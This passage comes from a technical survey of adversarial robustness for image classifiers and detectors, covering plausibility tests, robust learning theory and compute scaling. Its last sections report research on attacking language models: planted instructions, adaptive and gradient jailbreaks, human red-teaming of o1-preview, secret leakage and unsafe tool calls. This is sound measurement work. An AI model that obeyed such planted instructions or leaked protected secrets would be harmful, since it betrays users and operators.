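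None of these papers attacks the other four detectors, which are by Miller et al., Raghuram et al., Jha et al., and Ma and Liu. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that reran many detectors, found that Ma and Liu's method caught most standard attacks at very high rates but did worse on two well-known attacks on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers.

### The comparison with 2026 classifiers

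Classifiers have improved since Tramèr made his comparison, so some of these claims may look less extraordinary now. Public comparisons mostly use a few standard radii, and most of the surveyed claims are for other radii. But a classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so results at the standard radii are enough to reassess several of the claims.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison keeps 75.28% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, so no model there exceeds 75.28% at a larger radius. Lee and colleagues' claim implies 81% at 10/255, and Li and colleagues' claim implies 80% at 13/255, so both still exceed the record. Roth and colleagues' claim of 66% at 4/255 was already below the best classifier and still is. Ma and Liu's 96% at 2/255 exceeds even the 93.6% clean accuracy of Bunzel's most robust model, although a model trained for such small changes might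 do better.

The two claims above concern ℓ2 radii of 1.45 and 2, well beyond the standard 0.5. Progress at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 gives a rough idea of what to expect at those radii. Tramèr's CIFAR-10 classifier for ℓ∞ had a robust accuracy of 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, so its accuracy at 8/255 was between the two. The record at 8/255 has therefore risen by about 16 percentage points at most, or slightly more if his attack was too weak. To match the claims, classifiers would have had to gain 45 points at radius 1.45 and 46 at radius 2. Gains at one distance don't have to match gains at another, but a difference that large is unlikely. Ordinary progress could, however, have closed the gap for Feinman and colleagues' claim, which implied 43% at a radius of 1.35 when the best classifier had 36%.

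Results on ImageNet have changed more. In 2024 Zeyu Wang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 71% at 4/255, so their model must do at least as well at 1/255, where Ma and Liu's claim implies 68%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's claim of 76% at 5/255 is still higher than that model can reach. But Wang and colleagues trained on a much larger collection of images from the web. The classifier from Theorem 4 uses only the detector's own training data, so the fair comparison is with classifiers trained on ImageNet alone. This makes the 71% result weaker evidence that Ma and Liu's claim is plausible.

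Most of the verdicts therefore still hold, and all the largest gaps on CIFAR-10 probably remain. The small gaps, such as Yu and colleagues' two points, were never a strong reason for suspicion.

### Certified detectors

Tramèr also compared two CIFAR-10 defences whose robustness figures are proved, so those figures can't be the result of a weak attack. The defences are a 2020 classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues and a 2021 detector by Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter.

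| Detector's radius | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

Since the classifier has 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, Theorem 5 implies that a detector exists with at least 39% at 8/255. The published detector comes within two points of this, and within one point at the larger radius. Tramèr thinks this match further supports his view that, with current techniques, detectors can handle changes about twice as large as classifiers can.

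The figures offer modest support, because there are only two pairs of them and the theorems would hold even if the figures were far apart. Certified figures also depend on the proof method, so two defences with similar methods could have similar figures for that reason alone.

The comparison gives developers of certified detectors a baseline to beat. A detector that accepts only the inputs that Zhang and colleagues' classifier can certify reaches 39% at 8/255, slightly more than the purpose-built detector. But it also accepts and correctly labels only 39% of clean images, so a purpose-built detector could still be worth having if it accepts more of them.

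### A suspicious claim is not a refuted one

A claim that fails Tramèr's test may still be correct, because the detector's developers may have made a breakthrough. Passing the test also doesn't show that a claim is right. The detector by Roth and colleagues passes, although Tramèr and colleagues had already found an attack that it never detected. We can't judge from the record of attacks how well the test separates good detectors from bad ones. Researchers broke or weakened nine of the 12 detectors with suspicious claims, and broke one of the two that passed. Every surveyed detector that they attacked lost accuracy, so someone who distrusted all detectors would have done just as well as someone who used the test.

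The test is still useful to readers and reviewers because it takes a minute and doesn't require access to the detector. It works best when authors report robust risk with detection directly, as Tramèr asked them to. Chen and colleagues adopted his definition for CPR, their detector, which rejects inputs near the decision boundary. CPR's robust accuracy of 57.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies that a slow classifier exists with the same robust accuracy at 4/255. That is far below the 79% that ordinary classifiers had already reached, so the test gives no reason to doubt the claim.

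To refute a claim, someone has to find inputs that the detector gets wrong, and a failed search might only mean that the attack was too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking for this by altering the defended network slightly, so that every image must have an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation, and then running the same attack again. If the attack can't find examples that are known to exist, its failure on the original network is no evidence of robustness. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this check, while the stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed it.

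## How much data does robustness need if computing is free?

Tramèr's test is convincing only if robust classifiers are limited by training data rather than computing power. In August and September 2026, two papers settled how much data robustness needs in the worst case when computing power is unlimited. Learning a robust classifier takes at most a constant factor more examples than learning an ordinary one from the same family.

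### How theorists measure a family of classifiers

Bubeck and colleagues' learner chooses from a finite list of candidates, and the amount of data it needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Most useful classes of classifiers are infinite because their weights can be any real numbers. Theorists therefore measure a class by how flexibly it can label inputs. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of giving each input one of two labels, some classifier in the class produces exactly those labels. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

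Consider the class of all classifiers on the line that answer A below some threshold and B at or above it. They can give any single input either label. But they can't shatter two inputs, because none of them answers B on the smaller and A on the larger, so d is 1.

The standard framework is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". The learner sees n examples from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a classifier whose error is within η of the best in the class, whatever the distribution is. In the realizable case, where some classifier in the class makes no errors, the number of examples this takes is, up to a constant factor,

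(d + log(1/δ)) / η.

In the agnostic case, where the class may contain no perfect classifier, η² replaces η. Robust PAC learning is the same problem with robust risk in place of error.

Robust learning also involves the dual VC dimension, d*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in the class for which every combination of answers occurs at some input. For thresholds, d* is 1, because an input that gets B from the higher of two thresholds also gets B from the lower one, so one combination never occurs. In general d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, and some classes reach that limit, so a class with d = 10 can have d* = 2,047. For classifiers with flat boundaries, d* is about the same as d.

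A proper learner must return a classifier from the class, while an improper learner may return anything, such as a majority vote of several classifiers. This restriction makes little difference in ordinary learning, but it can matter a lot under attack, because a vote can be robust even if none of the voters is. Suppose three classifiers each mislabel a different point in the ball around an input. An attacker can defeat any one of them, but at least two are right at every point in the ball, so their majority vote is right throughout it.

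### The search moves into training

Robust empirical risk minimisation, or RERM, is a proper learner. Given training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), it returns the classifier h in the class that minimises

(1/n) × the number of i for which some z with d(xᵢ, z) ≤ ε has h(z) ≠ yᵢ.

Here d(xᵢ, z) is the distance between two inputs, not the VC dimension. To score one candidate on one example, the learner must check whether the candidate mislabels any point in the ball. This is the same kind of exhaustive search that Tramèr's classifier runs at prediction time. On CIFAR-10, RERM would have to search 50,000 balls for each candidate.

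Adversarial training only approximates robust empirical risk minimization (RERM). To study data separately from computing, theorists assume a learner can run RERM exactly, and they count how many times it does.

### A task on which robustness takes more data

The best-known evidence that robustness needs extra data comes from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Their task has two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. Each input has k values and is the label multiplied by a fixed but unknown vector θ, plus random noise. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation σ of up to a small constant times k^(1/4). For large k, the noise in any one value can be much larger than the signal.

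One example is still enough to learn an accurate classifier. The learner multiplies the example by its label, uses the result as weights, and labels a new input by the sign of its weighted sum. The signal shifts this sum by about k in the right direction, while the noise shifts it by about σ²√k. Because σ²√k is a small fraction of k, the error rate is at most 1% with high probability.

An attacker who can move every value by ε shifts the sum by ε times the total size of the weights. With one example, the weights are mostly noise of size σ, so the shift is roughly ε × σ × k. For a fixed ε this outgrows k as inputs get larger. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, and the attack stops working once εσ/√n is small. That takes a number of examples of order

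ε²√k.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√k / log k examples, every learner's expected robust risk is at least (1 − 1/k)/2, about the same as guessing. The proof uses the best possible estimate of θ from the training data, scaled to match the new inputs the learner should expect. If no entry of this vector exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract it from every +1 input and add it to every −1 input. Given the training data, the two classes then have the same distribution. Unlimited computing doesn't help, because the attack works whenever the examples leave too much uncertainty about θ. By Theorem 4, the same limit applies to detectors at radius 2ε.

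A small change to the task removes the need for extra data. In a second model, every value is +1 or −1 and agrees with a hidden pattern slightly more than half the time. One example again gives an accurate classifier. Linear classifiers need many more examples to become robust, but a learner can round every value to +1 or −1 before using its weights. Rounding undoes any attack that changes each value by less than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, the step made no significant difference. An adversarially trained network reached 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images, about 50 points lower than on its training images.

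### Why fitting every training ball can fail

A gap that large suggests that RERM may be the wrong method. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that it can be. In the paper's example, the inputs all have the label +1 and are so far apart that their balls don't overlap. Each classifier outputs +1 everywhere except at single points inside some of the balls, where it outputs −1, and no two classifiers output −1 at the same point.

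The VC dimension of this class is only 1. If two points are flaws of the same classifier, every classifier gives them the same label. If they are flaws of different classifiers, no classifier labels both −1. In either case, the two points cannot receive all four combinations of labels.

Now suppose there are 300 inputs, and for every choice of 100 of them the class contains a classifier with flaws in exactly those 100 balls. The task uses only 200 of the inputs, all equally often. One classifier is robust on the task, the one whose flaws all lie near the 100 unused inputs. A learner that has seen 100 examples can avoid flaws near those, but it can't tell which of the other inputs the task uses. On average, at least 50 of its classifier's flaws will lie near inputs that the task does use, so its expected robust risk is at least 50/200, or 25%. More examples would solve this particular task,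 but the same construction works with larger numbers. By combining all sizes into one class, Montasser and colleagues obtained a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any fixed number of examples. (Bubeck and colleagues' guarantee still holds. The list for 300 inputs has more than 10^81 entries, and their learner needs more data as the list grows.)

An improper learner could answer +1 everywhere and be perfectly robust. The failure also depends on counting an error at any point in the ball, however rare. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies classifiers that may fail on a small share of the perturbations. It describes classes where this relaxation brings the number of examples down to what ordinary learning needs, even if the permitted share is tiny.

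For the general case, Montasser and colleagues designed an improper learner that works for every class with a finite VC dimension. It runs RERM on small subsets of the training data and combines the results by boosting, which repeatedly adds a classifier that does well where the earlier ones did badly. The final vote is correct at every point in every training ball. It can also be reconstructed from only about d × d* of the training examples. A rule that depends on so few examples but fits all of them is unlikely to fit them by chance. The learner therefore needs an amount of data proportional to d × d*, up to logarithmic factors, and d* can be exponential in d. With n training examples, it also needs about n^d runs of RERM, which is about 10^30 runs when n = 1,000 and d = 10.

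### A vote of robust classifiers

For seven years, nobody knew whether robustness required exponentially more data in the worst case. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that it doesn't, using a much simpler learner based on bagging. Bagging is a standard technique from the 1990s that trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by voting.

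1. Pick a random number t between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples, and run RERM on them.
3. Repeat this a number of times proportional to d* + log(1/δ), and return the majority vote.

If some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, the vote's robust risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

(d + log(1/δ)) / n.

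Voting helps because it removes the advantage an attacker gets from seeing the finished classifier. If the attacker had to choose one point in every ball before the learner drew its training set, learning to label those fixed points would be an ordinary problem with VC dimension at most d, and RERM would mislabel only about d/n of them on new examples. A real attacker can wait, inspect the finished classifier and find its particular flaw. But when the classifier is a vote over all possible training sets, the best point to attack is the one that the largest share of RERM's possible outputs mislabel, and the attacker could have worked that out in advance. So only about d/n of the examples have a ball containing a point that half of these outputs get wrong.

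The number d* appears only because nobody can average over all possible training sets, so a sample of voters has to replace the full vote. The sample must match the full vote closely enough at every input at once, and a sample whose size is proportional to d* does so.

Montasser also proved that some classes need this many runs of RERM. For any number of examples and any d, there is a class with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which a learner that runs RERM fewer than d* times can have at least a one-in-three chance of returning a classifier with a robust risk above 20%. For d = 10, 2,046 runs may not be enough, even with a trillion examples. Bagging may take several times 2,047 runs, because its guarantee has an unspecified constant. In ordinary learning, a vote of three classifiers is enough for the optimal rate.

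The reason is that the classifiers RERM returns can tie. In Montasser's class for d = 10, up to 1,023 classifiers can be wrong at the same input. Suppose RERM has returned 2,046 different classifiers, and split them into two equal groups. The class has an input with true label +1 at which exactly the first group is wrong, and another with true label −1 at which exactly the second group is wrong. At both inputs, the first group answers −1 and the second answers +1, so these answers can't show which label is true. The learner has access to the class only through RERM, and the proof scrambles the inputs so that nothing else distinguishes the two. With 2,047 different classifiers, at most 1,023 can be wrong at any input, so the majority is right.

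### A proof by counting

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same bound for the realizable case, and also proved the optimal bound for the agnostic case, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (September 2026). Their learner runs RERM on every subset of the training examples, including the empty one, and takes a majority vote. With m examples, this takes 2^m runs of RERM, which is more than 10^30 for 100 examples and about 10^15,051 for CIFAR-10's 50,000.

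The proof for the realizable case is short. Leave out each training example in turn, build the vote from the others, and check whether it mislabels any point in the left-out example's ball. Count each example where it does as a failure, and let q be the number of failures. For each failure, pick one mislabeled point in the ball as the witness. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that q is at most 60d, however large m is.

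Half of the 2^m subsets leave out any given example. If the vote over those subsets is wrong at the example's witness, at least half of their classifiers are wrong there, which is at least a quarter of the classifiers from all subsets. So the classifiers from all subsets are wrong at an average of at least q/4 of the q witnesses. Since no classifier can be wrong at more than q witnesses, at least one subset in 16 must produce a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more.

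Next, count patterns. A class with VC dimension d can't produce all 2^q patterns of right and wrong answers on the q witnesses. When q is at least d, a standard result called Sauer's lemma limits it to (eq/d)^d patterns, where e is about 2.718. So some single pattern, with at least q/5 errors, must come from at least

2^m / (16 × (eq/d)^d)

different subsets.

But RERM is right everywhere in the ball of any example it trains on, since the class contains a classifier that is robust on all of them. If a subset's classifier is wrong at a witness, the subset must have left that example out. Every subset that produces the pattern therefore leaves out the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do that. Comparing the two counts gives

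2^(q/5) ≤ 16 × (eq/d)^d.

The left side grows much faster than the right as q increases, and the inequality fails once q reaches 60d.

A new example is no different from one removed at random, so the vote's expected robust risk is at most about 60d/m. With d = 10 and 60,000 examples, this bound is about 1%. It doesn't depend on the size of the ball, and it holds for any set of allowed changes, including the patches that Tramèr's theorems don't cover.

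The learner turns this average into a guarantee that holds with high probability by building a vote from each of many initial stretches of the data and taking a majority of those votes. A practical version samples random subsets instead of using all of them. The table compares the learners' guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Learner | Robust risk after n examples | With d = 10 and d* = 2,047 | Runs of RERM |
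|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, boosting | d × d* / n | 20,470 / n | n^d |
| Montasser, bagging | d / n | 10 / n | d* |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, all subsets | d / n | 10 / n | 2^n |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, sampled subsets | d / n | 10 / n | n × d* |

In the agnostic case, even the best classifier in the class has some robust risk, R*. Hanneke and Shaeiri replace the simple majority with a threshold that the learner sets using held-out examples. Its robust risk then exceeds R* by at most a constant times

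√(R* × (d + log(1/δ)) / m) + (d + log(1/δ)) / m.

Montasser's bound for this case is larger by logarithmic factors. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound is optimal up to a constant factor, because ordinary learning, the special case in which the attacker can't change anything, already needs this much data.

### Why the Gaussian result still holds

These bounds are consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robustness can take far more data. The 2026 papers compare the hardest distribution for ordinary learning with the hardest for robust learning, whereas Schmidt and colleagues compare the two kinds of learning on one distribution. For linear classifiers on k values, d is about k, so when k is 10,000 the general bounds are roughly 10,000 examples with or without an attacker, ignoring constants and the target error. On the Gaussian task, ordinary learning takes one example and robust learning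 takes on the order of 100. The task's convenient structure makes both easier than the worst case, but it helps ordinary learning much more.

The bounds also compare robust and ordinary learning within the same class, but a task may need a much larger class for robustness than for accuracy. In Prach and Lampert's artificial task, the sign of the last value gives the label of every clean input. A class that only reads that sign has a VC dimension of 1. A class that contains a robust classifier for every possible rule must be able to label 2^22 combinations in any way, so its VC dimension is at least 2^22, or about 4.2 million. Robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning within that larger class, but ordinary learning can use the smaller one.

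For the same reasons, we can't use the bounds to judge whether CIFAR-10 has enough images. Large networks can fit its 50,000 training images even with random labels, which suggests a VC dimension of at least about 50,000. The bound of 60d/m is then above 100%, which makes it useless. The equivalent bound for ordinary learning is useless here too, yet ordinary networks label new photographs very well. The theorems do rule out one general argument for Tramèr's side, that robustness takes more data whatever the task, so his case has to rest on what happens with real photographs.

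### Seeing the test inputs and rejecting some

Before 2026, researchers had found other ways to avoid the exponential bound. One is transductive learning, in which the learner receives all the test inputs, possibly altered, before labeling any of them. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2021 that this reduces the data needed to an amount proportional to d, up to a logarithmic factor. Their learner looks for a classifier in the class that is correct throughout the ball around each training input and constant over the ball around each test input. If an attacker moved x to z, the classifier gives both the same label. A ball of radius ε around z can reach points 2ε from x, so to guarantee that such a classifier exists, they assume the class contains one with zero robust risk at radius 2ε.

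Palumbo and colleagues weakened this assumption by adding Tramèr's step from classifier to detector. They take the point z′ a third of the way from x to z. Since z′ is within ε/3 of x, the 2021 result guarantees the right label there for most test inputs, and it requires robustness only at 2ε/3. The detector rejects z if the label changes anywhere within ε/3 of it. The balls of radius ε/3 around z′ and z touch, so if the detector accepts z, then z has the same label as z′. The error bound is unchanged from 2021, but with the same data the attacker's range can be three times as large.

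But the learner doesn't know where z′ is, so it looks for a classifier whose label is constant around every possible z′. In the realizable case, this means constant within ε of z. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that under the weaker assumption there may be no such classifier, and then the theorem guarantees nothing. When there is one, its label is constant around every test input, so the detector built from it never rejects any of them.

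The 2026 bounds remove most of the theoretical advantage. Palumbo and colleagues compared their result with a bound for ordinary robust learning that was exponential in d, and that bound is now linear. Combining the new bounds with Tramèr's Theorem 5 also gives a better detector. If the class contains a classifier with zero robust risk at ε/2, Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner returns a classifier whose robust risk at ε/2 is of order d/n. For the usual norms, Theorem 5 turns that classifier into a detector with the same robust risk at ε. This approach requires robustness only at ε/2 instead of 2ε/3, the learner doesn't need the test inputs, and the detector always exists.

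Transduction keeps two advantages. The 2021 learner needs only a single classifier from the class, whereas learners without access to the test inputs may need a vote among d* or more classifiers. The 2021 learner also still works if the attacker has altered the training inputs.

In experiments, rejection helped more than the test inputs did. Palumbo and colleagues used a heuristic version of their method to train a small network on CIFAR-10, and the network reached 73.9% robust accuracy with detection against perturbations of up to 8/255. The same kind of network reached 44.8% with ordinary adversarial training and no rejection. Robust accuracy for their method fell to 72.5% when they left the test inputs out of training but kept the reject option, and to 51.6% when they kept the test inputs but removed the reject option.

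## Does more computing buy robustness when the data stay fixed?

We can't tell from worst-case theorems whether CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough for a robust classifier, so we have to check the premise behind Tramèr's test against experiments. When he published the test in 2022, the evidence seemed to support this premise. Adversarially trained networks could already be fully robust on their training images, and extra data made them more robust on new ones. The best CIFAR-10 model of 2020 reached 57.14% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 when trained on the dataset alone, and 65.87% when its developers added images from the web.

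Tramèr mentioned two ways to use vastly more computing on the same data: training models with exponentially many parameters, or searching exhaustively through network designs. He didn't know whether either would improve robustness.

### Training on generated images

By then, researchers had already found another way, which was to spend the computing on making more training images. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used nothing but CIFAR-10's own training set:

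1. Take a diffusion model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier, both trained on the 50,000 images.
2. Generate new images with the diffusion model and label them with the ordinary classifier.
3. Adversarially train a new classifier on a mixture of original and generated images.

Robust accuracy rose from 57.14% to 63.58% with a million generated images, and to 66.10% with 100 million images and longer training. The last figure is slightly higher than that of the best model trained with extra images from the web. The main test was AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attacks aren't redesigned for each defence, but they have worked well on adversarially trained networks, which contain nothing unusual that might make the attacks fail.

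Even extremely blurry generated images improved robustness slightly. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images of each class and drew 100,000 samples from it. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 percentage points when these samples made up a fifth of each training batch.

The CIFAR-10 record that Tramèr used as evidence of a data shortage probably also depended in part on using computing to generate training images. The classifier, by Rebuffi and colleagues, comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which already used diffusion-generated images for training. In a later table of the best models trained without outside data, all of Rebuffi and colleagues' entries used a million generated images.

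That table comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023). They replaced the diffusion model with a newer one, also trained only on CIFAR-10, and raised the record to 70.69%. In the experiment most relevant to Tramèr's premise, they trained a smaller network for different numbers of epochs, with and without generated images. Each epoch covered 50,000 images in total, so it took the same computing in both cases.

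| Epochs | Original images only, best point in training | Original images only, end of training | With 20 million generated images, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54.57% | 44.89% | 63.84% |
| 800 | 53.13% | 44.58% | 65.63% |
| 1,600 | not tested | not tested | 67.10% |
| 2,400 | not tested | not tested | 67.30% |

Trained on the original images alone, the network peaked before epoch 90 and then got worse, so Tramèr was right that more of the same training doesn't help. With generated images in the mixture, six times as much training added about 3.5 points.

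Using more computation to generate the images also improved robustness, up to a point. Each denoising step requires a pass through the diffusion model. Training on a million images gave a robust accuracy of 57.78% when each image was made in 5 steps and 63.35% when each was made in 20, but 40 steps gave no further gain. Adding more images helped less after the first half million. In runs of 400 epochs, robust accuracy was 62.76% with 500,000 generated images and 64.53% with 50 million.

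These images contain no new observations of the world. Like every learning method, a diffusion model brings in its designers' assumptions about what photographs look like, but Tramèr's argument holds only the training set fixed. Generating images therefore counts as a way to turn computing into robustness. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adversarial training improves further when the classifier also learns to match a diffusion model's internal representations.

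Gowal and colleagues also considered what unlimited computing could do in principle. Suppose the ordinary classifier is right on every realistic image. Suppose also that the generator can produce every realistic image, and never produces an altered one that fools the ordinary classifier. They argue that a large enough network, trained on enough generated images, would then be as robust as possible, even if most of those images looked nothing like photographs. (They rule out misleading images only within the attacker's range of a realistic one. The condition needs twice that range, because the balls around two images can overlap up to that distance.)

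Those conditions can be impossible to meet without more data. In Prach and Lampert's artificial task, a generator that hasn't learned the hidden rule would get the last value wrong in about half of its new combinations. An ordinary classifier that relies on that value would then mislabel those combinations, and more computing would only produce more mislabelled examples. Generated photographs help because a diffusion model can learn a good deal about new photographs from 50,000 old ones.

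### How far more training can go

Spending more on training has had poor returns unless the method also improved. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the network's size, the length of training, the strength of the training attack and several other choices, including whether to add a million generated images. For a given amount of computing C, the best robust accuracy, in per cent, was roughly

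50.86 × C^0.01.

Ten times as much computing multiplies the accuracy by only 1.023, raising 60% to about 61.4%. By this formula, the rise in the record from 66.10% to 70.69% would have taken several hundred times as much computing. Wang and colleagues achieved it by using a better generator, with the same size of network, the same number of epochs and half as many generated images.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took the quality of the generated images into account. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the network's loss under attack:

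loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as images are added. E is the loss that remains however large N and D get, and it is higher when the generator is worse. According to the fits, earlier record holders used networks that were too large for the number of images. Bartoldson and colleagues balanced the two better, used more computing, and raised the record to 73.71%.

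The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. This forecast is also too optimistic for fixed data, because it assumes an unlimited supply of generated images as good as fresh CIFAR-10 photographs. With images from one of the better real generators, the loss can never fall below 0.56. With perfect images, it would already be down to 0.53 after 10^25 operations. A second version of the formula puts these figures at 0.55 and 0.56. So with fixed data, even infinite computing of this kind would lower the loss only about as far as 10^25 operations would with unlimited data.

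Part of the predicted limit comes from attacks that change what an image shows. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the record network. By the team's criteria, 727 of them no longer clearly showed the labeled object, and some clearly showed a different one. If people got all the other test images right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. These attacks targeted a network, so attacks aimed at people could only lower that figure. The study is very small, but it suggests that human vision is not fully robust at 8/255 either.

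The 90% figure is a forecast for one training method and doesn't limit which classifiers can exist. Yang and colleagues trained a network on the test images, and it came close to 100% at almost the same radius.

For language models, the effect of more training is less clear. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that the evidence hasn't settled whether larger models are more robust, and warns that results can change if the attacker also gets more computing. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore measures how much computing an attacker needs to make a model produce harmful answers. It compares versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, from different stages of training. Of the versions trained to behave safely, the one that had learned only from example answers was the hardest to break. Later training on preferences and on tasks with checkable answers made the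 model easier to break. This shows that more training can reduce robustness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of computing, because the later stages also introduce new data and new goals.

### Longer reasoning at prediction time

All of this computing goes into training, whereas Tramèr's classifier uses its extra computing at prediction time. Purification also computes more at prediction time, but much of its apparent robustness disappeared under stronger attacks. The best evidence that extra computing at prediction time can help comes from language models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

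In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how long each model reasoned on the same tasks, but left the model, and therefore its training data, unchanged. Neither model had adversarial training for these tasks. In a typical task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage of text. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42. As the model reasoned for longer, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero.

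In one adaptive attack, a second language model used feedback from each failed attempt to try again, up to 25 times. In another, the attacker used the target model's gradients to choose the strings of numbers that represent words inside it, which requires more access than real attackers usually have. Longer reasoning helped against this attack on nearly every task, although an attacker who could choose enough of these strings without restriction still succeeded almost every time. The researchers also asked 40 people to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between.

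Longer reasoning did not help much when the rules were ambiguous. An attacker could rewrite a harmful request as an innocent-looking question about the same subject that the model could reasonably answer. At most settings, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than on typical cases, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12 open models, with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. The rate at which it protected a secret contained in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. But Wu and colleagues used only existing attack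 datasets, so their results are weak evidence about the worst case.

They also found that longer reasoning makes a model less safe if the attacker can read it. If every token has at least a probability p of giving away a secret, the probability of a leak somewhere in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is 0.01%, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may also use tools while it reasons. In a simulation of this, one model avoided unsafe tool calls in 100% of cases when its reasoning limit was 100 tokens and in about 87% when the limit was 8,000.

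### Why the result doesn't carry over to images

In the arithmetic tasks, the model can do the sum and has been told which text to ignore, so longer reasoning gives it more chances to resist the attack by applying what it already knows. A network that mislabels a slightly altered photograph may not have learned the features that would give the right answer, in which case thinking for longer won't supply them.

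OpenAI's image results fit this explanation. Zaremba and colleagues used 200 photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool other models. More reasoning reduced the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%, where it levelled off. The model also got better at recognising the unaltered photographs, so some of the seven-point drop may not have come from resisting attacks. An attack adapted to this model would probably have succeeded more often.

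In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that extra computing at prediction time helps more when the training data resemble the attacked inputs. They compared three related models that answer questions about images. LLaVA had no adversarial training, FARE had a little, and Delta2 had a lot. A gradient-based attack with full access to the model could change each pixel value by up to 64/255 to force a chosen wrong answer. The researchers added a defensive instruction to the prompt, repeated part of it up to five times as a simple way to use more computing, and counted how many steps the attack needed.

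| Model | No instruction | Stated once | Repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

Only the most robust model gained much, but these numbers don't show that computing was responsible. In the paper's example, the instruction tells the model to trust a written description over the image, and the description contains the answer to the question, that the ball is round. Most of Delta2's gain came from stating this once. Repeating it added 12.4 steps, and the averages are uncertain by 8 to 10 steps each. In many cases the attack still succeeded but took longer, which would not raise robust accuracy.

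Their other test used the same 200 altered photographs as OpenAI's. Step-by-step reasoning raised Delta2's accuracy from 62.0% to 73.0% on the altered photographs and from 62.0% to 72.5% on the unaltered versions. The alterations evidently had no effect on Delta2, so the test measured how much reasoning helps it recognise objects in general. LLaVA, which the alterations did affect, gained 12.5 points from reasoning on the unaltered photographs but only 6.5 on the altered ones.

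In the most recent comparison, *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models that reason in written text with models that reason in a few internal vectors, which takes much less computing. They tested eight models on six benchmarks. The models that reasoned internally were generally less robust, especially when the attacker had full access. The reduced computing could be the cause, but so could the different way these models represent their reasoning.

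### What this does to the plausibility test

Tramèr's general premise, that nobody knows how to turn computing into robustness with the data fixed, no longer holds and was already doubtful in 2022. Classifiers trained from the same 50,000 photographs reached 57.14% robust accuracy in 2020 and 70.69% in 2023, mostly because researchers used computing to generate more training images. Training data aren't the only limit in theory, either. In the artificial classes that Montasser constructed, a learner needs many runs of robust empirical risk minimisation, however many examples it has.

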